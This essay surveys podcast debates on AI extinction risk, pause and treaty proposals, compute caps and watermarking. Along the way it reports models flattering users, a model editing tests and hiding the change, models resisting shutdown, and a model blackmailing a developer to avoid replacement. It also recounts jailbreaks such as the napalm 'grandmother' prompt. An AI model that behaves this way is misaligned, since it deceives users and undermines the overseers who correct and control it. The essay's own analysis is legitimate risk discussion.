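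Greenberg suggested that the model might just be pleasing the user, which training had rewarded. Soares agreed that the distinction is unclear. If nobody who rated the answers was prone to psychosis, the model could not learn the difference between helping people and flattering them from the ratings.

The calculation also weakens Soares's argument here, because new technology has faults under either theory. If such failures were 90% likely under his theory and 60% likely under the hopeful one, they would only bring the confidence of the person in the example in the hopeful theory from 60% back to 50%.

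He described a more troubling case, which he thought involved Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Users asked it for a program that would pass certain tests, and it edited the tests to make them easier. When users objected, it apologized and did it again, but hid the change better. The hiding is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the request.

Greenberg also passed on a complaint from the public that climate scientists have data and models, while people worried about AI have only loose theoretical arguments. Soares compared the problem to choosing a dictator by letting a candidate run a village for a week. A benevolent candidate and a future despot would both behave well, so the trial is little help in predicting what either would do with an army. The comparison gives a good reason to distrust reassuring tests but no reason to think that any particular candidate is a despot.

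### From strange drives to extinction

The fourth step relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek many of the same things because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A system that can build its own infrastructure would gain from more energy and computers. Soares expects it to keep building until humans have no room to live, much as people build skyscrapers over ants.

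Greenberg pointed out that people often decide they have enough. Soares answered that they usually stop one pursuit to take up another, such as family instead of career, and that many unambitious people would still make wishes if they met a genie. He added that developers could perhaps build a lazy AI, but nobody would make money from it. That last point is weaker than it looks, because customers also want systems that stop when the job is done.

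He also takes no comfort in the thought that training might make an AI care about humans a little. People cared a little about wolves and bred them into dogs, and an AI with some preferences about humans might likewise remake people into something that suited it better.

His research made him more pessimistic. He and his colleagues looked for simple mathematical models of an AI that would let its makers correct its goal, and found flaws in every proposal. That is a reason for concern, but a small group's failure to find a solution is weak evidence that none exists.

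### Why it might be soon, and why people might not switch it off

Connor Leahy co-founded and runs Conjecture, an alignment company. In the Clearer Thinking episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), he gave an old and a new answer to the suggestion that people could simply turn a dangerous system off.

The older answer to why people couldn't just switch off a dangerous AI uses the example of a robot told to fetch coffee as fast as possible. When it crashes through a wall, its owner reaches for the off switch. The robot has no will to live, but it stops her because it can't deliver coffee once it is off. The newer answer is that companies won't want to switch AI off because their share prices depend on deploying it widely, and that hobbyists run open models on their own machines.

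Soares said that governments could make the world somewhat safer by installing off switches in data centers. But he expects a superintelligence to hide its intentions until it has copied itself elsewhere.

Leahy thought the danger was near because of programs like AutoGPT, which turns a language model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model writes a plan, then the program carries out a step, such as a web search, and feeds the result back into the model. When he started an early version, the suggested goal was to make as much money as possible.

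Greenberg saw a big gap between a greedy program and the end of the world. Leahy asked him to imagine a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, tireless and without conscience, working on the program's goal. Greenberg himself then said they could plausibly earn a billion dollars, use it to make 100,000 more copies and eventually build an army of drones.

Chains like this can seem more likely than they are. If each of three steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 34% chance. Leahy would reply that there are many other chains, and that someone who plays chess against Magnus Carlsen can predict the winner without predicting the moves.

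He also predicted that every two years would bring at least as much progress as the previous two, which has held up well. He considered AutoGPT's weaknesses engineering problems, and agents now complete software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have not caused the catastrophe he feared, but neither he nor his critics would expect one from systems still too weak to overpower anyone.

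### The doubters

Adam Russell is an anthropologist who directs the AI division of the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. He coined the word "apocaloptimism" for his position, which he explained in Clearer Thinking's *AI apocalypticism vs. AI optimism* (2024). He finds disaster and enormous benefit about equally plausible, and thinks either is more likely than "more of the same." He believes people's choices will determine which one happens.

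Greenberg sorted opinion on AI into four camps. The first, represented by Yudkowsky, expects AI to kill everyone. The second, represented by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expects something like paradise. The third sees AI as a useful tool that will change the economy modestly. The fourth worries about harms such as biased algorithms and social media that spreads outrage.

Russell thinks the first and last camps should want much the same things, because audits and more transparent systems would expose bias now and might prevent a catastrophe later. He would feel calmer if AI safety were a mature science with agreed standards, tested theories and confirmed results, but engineering is moving faster than the science.

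The overlap has a limit, which Soares's village illustrates. An audit can find bias in a lending program because the program doesn't behave better during an audit. Soares says that AI systems can already detect when someone is testing them, so an audit that works for bias may miss the danger he has in mind.

Russell also offered a reason to distrust strong reactions on both sides. The anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that people are unsettled by things that fall between familiar categories and often credit them with special powers. AI falls between person and machine, which may be why some people see it as a demon and others as a gift from God. This could explain the tone of the debate, but people who fear AI for poor reasons could still be right that it is dangerous.

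Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and the AI company Inflection, is much less worried. In the Clearer Thinking episode *Is AI development moving too fast or not fast enough?* (2023), he argued for developing AI faster. He said that every month of delay keeps AI medical assistants and tutors from people who have no doctor or good school, and that the leading companies care about safety. He also said that larger models have proved easier to align, though he considered the evidence for this stronger than a hypothesis but short of proof.

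Greenberg answered with examples of users tricking ChatGPT. One user asked for websites with pirated television shows, and ChatGPT refused. The user then asked which sites to avoid, and ChatGPT listed them. Hoffman said that such tricks get harder as models improve, and that search engines already provide much of the same information.

He also called fears about jobs "well overstated", although he expected one customer service worker to replace ten. He argued that a company whose salespeople became ten times as productive would be happy to keep them all. Greenberg replied that many jobs are one step in a larger process, and speeding up one step only means that it needs fewer people.

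Hoffman has a financial interest in fast progress, but his claim about alignment is testable. Soares's reply to Greenberg is an objection to that claim, since a larger model might simply be better at producing the behavior that trainers reward. Hoffman was mostly discussing people who misuse an obedient tool, while Soares is worried about a system that disobeys.

### How fast will AI improve?

Rutt saw no chance that a language model alone would start a runaway process in which AI designs ever smarter AI. He thought the kind of system that could do so was "maybe 20 years away", though some people were saying five. Greenberg said that 20 years is not very long.

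A runaway AI was only one of the six risks Rutt described. He also worried about governments using facial recognition to build police states, and about people handing over so many decisions that they lose the ability to make them. Greenberg added the danger that one company might come to do most of the world's mental work.

Rutt noticed that each new GPT model took about eight times the resources of the last and was roughly twice as capable. Four more steps would take about 4,000 times the resources for 16 times the ability, so he expected progress from size alone to hit limits. He may have been right about size, but developers found other ways to improve models, including the training in reasoning that Soares described. Rutt guessed that GPT-4 could write a program of about 300 lines, and today's agents can write much longer ones.

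He was too optimistic about open models, which anyone can download and modify. He expected one to match GPT-5 within 18 months, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. His estimate that open models would trail the best models by about six months was more accurate, since they are still some months behind.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews the heads of AI companies on his own podcast, was undecided about how AI will turn out. In Clearer Thinking's *Human evolution and AI evolution* (2024), he said that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, seemed to believe that a few more years of making models bigger would produce human-level AI, but that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not seem to believe this.

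Patel imagined companies staffed entirely by AI that could copy their best workers a thousand times. But humans took thousands of years to learn to run large organizations, so he expected AI companies to need many years too. He thought fears of a sudden takeover depend on a rapid jump from human-level to superhuman AI. Greenberg wasn't reassured, because he thought even human-level AI would transform the world if a million copies each worked at 10,000 times human speed.

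Soares says his argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself. If Patel is right, the danger Soares describes would come later, but that alone would not remove it.

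## What do guests want done about AI, and where does Greenberg stand?

Soares expects superintelligence to kill everyone, and several guests who share at least some of his fear have proposed ways to stop companies from building it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with powerful technologies, above all AI. Malo Bourgon heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the campaign group PauseAI in 2023. Kat Woods of Nonlinear also wants AI development to slow down, while Reid Hoffman wants it to speed up.

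| Guest | What to restrict | Who would enforce it | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Computing power above a cap; systems that are autonomous, general and highly intelligent at once | Regulators and courts, backed by a US–China understanding | Governments that believe they can control superintelligence |
| Bourgon | Training above a fixed amount of computing | The US and China, with inspectors | Hidden chips and more efficient training |
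| Meindertsma | Training of the largest models until they are provably safe | Governments that track chip sales | No agreed meaning of "provably safe" |
| Woods | Training beyond the scale of existing models | Leading countries first, then others | Developers who move abroad |
| Hoffman | Little except the open release of powerful models | Mainly the leading companies | Leaders who turn out to be careless |

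### What to restrict

In Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), Aguirre distinguished safety from control. Parents keep their children safe without taking orders from them, and employees may obey a chief executive whose aims they dislike. He thinks most people want AI they can control. But autonomy means acting without human input, which control requires, so the more autonomous an AI is, the less people can control it.

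Speed makes the conflict worse. If an AI ran a thousand times faster than its owner, waiting an hour for her answer would be like waiting six weeks. If she told it to design a fusion reactor, it could keep stopping to ask questions such as how large the reactor should be, but she would benefit from its speed only if she let it decide for itself.

Companies already give their staff autonomy and keep control through budgets, audits and the power to fire people. Similar methods could work on AI as long as people can understand what it did and repair any damage. Aguirre's argument is strongest for systems so capable that people can do neither.

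Greenberg asked Aguirre whether more powerful models might be easier to control because they better anticipate what people want. Aguirre agreed that they understand people better but saw less reason to think they would care. He also said that models were becoming harder to control, citing newer ones that had tried to avoid shutdown in tests and one of Anthropic's that had tried to blackmail a developer to prevent its replacement. The blackmail case shows that a more capable model has more ways to misbehave, but it doesn't show that such a model misbehaves more often.

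Aguirre would cap the computing power that developers may use to train and run a model. Below the cap, he would rely on safety standards and legal liability. A company whose system was highly autonomous, general and intelligent would face strict liability, which means paying for harm even if nobody can prove carelessness. Systems with only one or two of those properties would get a "safe harbor" with milder rules. Examples include self-driving cars, which are autonomous but not general, and AlphaFold, which is very capable but only predicts the shapes of proteins.

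This would push companies towards specialized tools without the government having to design them. But a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth, so liability is least effective at deterring the worst disasters, and the cap has to prevent those.

Bourgon gave figures for such a cap in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). His institute's draft treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of training runs above 10²². People could keep using existing models. Companies already train above the proposed limit, which the institute set low because training methods keep getting more efficient.

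Owners would also have to register any cluster with the power of 16 or more H100s, a type of Nvidia chip for AI. A rough calculation shows what smaller clusters could do. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 15 unregistered chips would reach the ceiling after

10²⁴ ÷ (15 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds, or a little over five years.

They would reach the monitored range in about 19 days, so small owners could break that rule unnoticed but not the main one.

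Meindertsma's condition for further training is harder to define. In Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024), he called for a pause on the largest models until developers can guarantee mathematically that a new one won't escape human control or help someone make a biological or cyber weapon. Greenberg asked how this could apply to an AI that finds flaws in software. A programmer can use it to repair her own code, but a criminal can use it to attack someone else's, and the AI can't determine whose code it is reading. Meindertsma conceded the point. He wasn't convinced that anyone could build a provably safe system and couldn't say exactly how to define one.

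Greenberg added that a company founder might find the proposal "frustratingly vague", since it would give her no criteria for starting again. Meindertsma replied that people can undo a pause but not the creation of superhuman AI. That is a good reason to stop too early rather than too late. But a pause that ends only when someone meets an impossible condition is a permanent ban, and it would forgo every benefit that later models would have brought.

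His main example of danger has held up well. In 2024 he warned that AI could cut the price of an undiscovered security flaw from about $100,000 to a few cents, while defenders would still need weeks to install fixes. Two years later, Bourgon said that Anthropic's Mythos model seemed at least as good as most of the world's experts at finding and exploiting such flaws.

Woods was more flexible about the details. In Clearer Thinking's *Concrete actions anyone can take to help improve AI safety* (2024), she suggested treating AI like medicine, which companies must show to be safe before they sell it. She gave a ban on training runs larger than the one behind ChatGPT as one way to slow development, but was willing to leave the method to policymakers and technical experts.

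### Who would enforce it

All four would work mainly through chips, because so few companies can make them. According to Bourgon, three companies design the chips in the big data centers, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures 90% of them, and one Dutch company builds the machines that make them. Aguirre thought it "preposterous" that someone could secretly run 100,000 of these chips in a basement, using a gigawatt of power for a month.

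Bourgon wants the US and China to agree first and then bring in their allies. They would move their AI chips into data centers that both sides can monitor. His institute took the idea of a neutral inspection agency from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons. It took "challenge inspections", which a party can demand if it suspects cheating, from the START treaty between the US and the Soviet Union. The practice of declaring facilities and opening them to monitoring comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

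Bourgon gave an example from genetics of a taboo that doesn't rely on inspectors. He said that tens of thousands of people could alter human genes in ways that later generations would inherit, but scientists agreed not to, and those who do lose their funding and their colleagues' respect. A similar taboo might discourage AI research that inspectors can't see, but it would be harder to maintain because companies and governments expect far more money and power from AI than from gene editing.

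Greenberg offered nuclear power as another technology that governments had drastically slowed. Bourgon agreed but called the slowdown "kind of a tragedy", because he thinks the risks didn't justify giving up so much. The example supports his claim that governments can hold back a technology, and also shows they can do so by mistake.

He would start with a smaller step than a treaty on training. China and the US could both stop their companies from openly releasing models with dangerous hacking skills, and each could easily check whether the other complied. Later they could notify each other of large training runs.

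Greenberg asked whether the top companies could reach an agreement among themselves instead. Bourgon said that this would help, but that competition law may forbid it and other companies might not join.

Woods recommended that individuals donate to or volunteer for PauseAI, post about the issue online and phone their elected representatives, which she said can take three minutes. Meindertsma's experience suggests that attention is hard to keep. His largest protest had drawn about 20 people, and journalists lost interest after the first few protests. He took comfort from surveys in which about 70% of people supported slowing AI down, but Greenberg pointed out that the same people may think much more about health care and their children's schools.

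### What could defeat it

Greenberg asked Bourgon how easily a country could cheat or acquire chips in secret. Bourgon answered that inspectors could start with simple methods from nuclear arms control, and that chips could later report their location and stop working unless they renewed a license every month or so. He said most of the necessary hardware exists, but engineers still have to make it hard enough to tamper with. He added that even if a country disabled the controls, other countries would notice when a whole data center stopped reporting.

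Better training methods are a more serious problem, because they make any fixed limit weaker over time. If they halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would fit under Bourgon's ceiling in less than seven years. He hopes to gain 10 or 20 years, so the parties would have to keep lowering the ceiling or slow the research. His proposal would also ban some research, but he admits that theoretical work is very hard to verify, and he describes the agreement as a stopgap.

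Woods expected some developers to move to countries without a pause, and called the effort to stop them "whack-a-mole". But she argued that any country that pauses has a selfish reason to make others pause too. Her example was Britain, which worked against slavery elsewhere after abolishing it on its own soil. Britain had a navy to back its demands. The countries that control the supply of chips have comparable leverage over AI, but most others don't.

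Woods also claimed that the major players already agree, since each says it would stop if the others did. Greenberg asked whether they really want AI to stop or just don't want anyone to get ahead of them. Woods admitted that they might only be saying the right thing, but she wanted to hold them to it.

Bourgon's hopes depend on leaders changing their minds. He said that Ronald Reagan was depressed for two weeks after watching *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and that this helped persuade him to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. Greenberg thought Donald Trump would act too if he believed AI endangered the whole world. But Reagan knew what nuclear weapons had done to two cities, and Bourgon accepts that nobody can point to a superintelligence in the same way. Giving up nuclear weapons also meant giving up little profit.

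Claire Boine, who teaches technology law at the European University Institute, thinks talk of an AI race with China helped create one. In Clearer Thinking's *Our relationship to chatbots* (2026), she said that American media and politicians compared it to the Cold War, even though China may have wanted industrial uses of AI while the US wanted human-level AI. She was unsure of this, but if she is right, China would give up less under a treaty than Americans assume. She also thinks governments can act fast enough. The European Union took four years to adopt its AI Act but less than two weeks to pass legislation after Russia invaded Ukraine.

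### The case for moving faster

In his June 2023 Clearer Thinking interview, Hoffman argued that a call for a pause persuades only conscientious people and so gives everyone else the lead. He expects some people to build powerful AI whatever others do, because they don't believe in the danger, accept it or care most about beating their rivals. His argument would hold even if the risks were large.

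If careful developers stay ahead, they can discover new kinds of attack first and build defenses, such as an assistant that screens email and text messages for fraud. They also have to release their models to learn how people will abuse them. One user asked ChatGPT to play a grandmother telling a bedtime story and got it to explain how to make napalm. Hoffman thinks developers can't foresee all such tricks. Delay would also postpone the medical assistants and tutors he hopes for.

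Greenberg asked whether Hoffman simply tolerates more risk than other people, since few would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Hoffman replied that somebody will always consider 10% acceptable, so the best response is to support the developers who worry most about safety. Greenberg pointed out that the most worried people think anyone building these systems is not worried enough.

He also had an answer to Hoffman's claim that larger models are easier to align. Failures become rarer but also more dangerous, and what matters is the product:

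expected harm = chance of failure × damage if it happens

If each new model halves the chance of failure but triples the damage, expected harm rises by 50%. Hoffman called this "a great point" and said his main worry was bad actors with better tools.

His argument against a voluntary pause is strong, and Bourgon agrees that one company stopping alone would achieve little. The argument is much weaker against a treaty that also binds careless developers, so whether to prefer Hoffman's plan depends largely on whether governments can enforce such a treaty.

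Some heads of AI companies say they would like to go slower but can't do so alone. Bourgon told Clearer Thinking about an interview at Davos in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that even a pause might be justified, because important safety problems remain unsolved, but that his competitors would race ahead if he stopped. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in the same interview that he and Hassabis could probably agree to proceed carefully, but that China would not stop. Bourgon takes these remarks as evidence of what the two men believe. Such remarks are easy to make while no treaty is on offer, but they would make it awkward for either man to oppose one.

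### Attachment to chatbots and moral status

Boine mostly studies people who fall in love with chatbots. She said a smoker can switch brands if the price triples, but someone who loves a particular chatbot can't replace it, which gives the company power over them. She suspects these relationships would be poor even if the company were honest, because a chatbot mirrors its user and has no needs of its own. She would change her mind about an AI that had feelings and could choose whether to stay. Greenberg prefers to define consciousness as the ability to experience anything, such as redness or pain, and he pointed out that a being might feel pain without being able to love. Such a being would make a poor partner but could still be wronged, so Boine's test for a good relationship can't determine whether an AI deserves moral concern. Bourgon thinks AI could be conscious in principle and that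 people would then have to ask what they owe it. He added that an AI could wipe out humanity without having any experiences.

### Greenberg's own views

Greenberg argues against optimists and pessimists alike when he interviews them, but sometimes he states a view of his own.

Greenberg made his most direct statement in April 2024, when Meindertsma asked whether he was worried. "I am worried about it," Greenberg said, adding that he feared AI would cause "tremendous damage to society". He was extremely uncertain when this would happen, and described a mostly abstract anxiety that came to mind fairly regularly. He did not say how likely he thought the damage was, or whether he expected extinction.

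Greenberg was more detached in an earlier answer to a listener, which Clearer Thinking aired after the Hoffman interview. He said that threats from human-level AI were "certainly not my focus" and that many people had smarter things to say about them. He seems to have recorded this some time before June 2023, since he spoke of GPT-4 as still in development. His one recommendation was that leading researchers should do much more to criticize each other's plans for making AI safe, and that the criticism should get back to the people who made the plans.

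By 2026 Greenberg was stressing who would control the technology. He told Bourgon in May that even if AI systems were controllable, the power they would give their owners was "extremely worrisome" in itself. In August he told Boine that solving the technical alignment problem would not stop people from using AI to do harm or concentrate power. Aguirre had been less concerned about this when Greenberg raised it in July 2025, because he doubted that an AI powerful enough to overwhelm the world would still obey one person. But Aguirre also feared a lasting surveillance state, which a government could build with far less powerful AI.

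Greenberg also worries about what he calls "lightgassing", the opposite of gaslighting, in which someone reinforces another person's false beliefs. He told Boine that chatbots now do this all the time. He instructs his own to argue every plausible side of a factual question and to tell him when he is wrong. He says this helps but doesn't solve the problem.

Greenberg did not endorse or reject a pause or a treaty in his interviews with Meindertsma, Woods and Bourgon. He told Bourgon that starting with small agreements and building on them was a "nice feature" of Bourgon's approach. In 2023 he agreed with Hoffman that powerful models are safer on company servers, where the company can monitor their use, but he expected open models to follow about a year behind no matter what anyone did.

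Greenberg takes his firmest policy position on a smaller matter, watermarking. In July 2025, answering listeners' criticisms on Clearer Thinking, he said every large AI company should watermark the text its models produce so that teachers and others can recognize it. In one method he described, the software makes a different half of all words slightly more likely each time the model chooses the next word. Readers don't notice, but a program that knows which words were favored at each step can count how often the text uses them.

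Ordinary text would do so about half the time. Suppose watermarked text does so 60% of the time. A human writer would reach 60% by chance in about one in five 25-word answers, so the test would prove little. In a 400-word essay, that chance falls to roughly 1 in 30,000.

A listener objected that watermarking might not work. Greenberg replied that someone involved had told him at least one company had a working version. He granted that a determined cheat could remove the watermark, have another AI reword the text or switch to a model without one. But he thinks the extra trouble and a small risk of getting caught would put many people off.

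That is reasonable for a student in a hurry but less convincing for organized propaganda, which Greenberg also fears. He named Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as companies that could introduce watermarks together, but a propagandist can run an open model on his own computers and omit the watermark.
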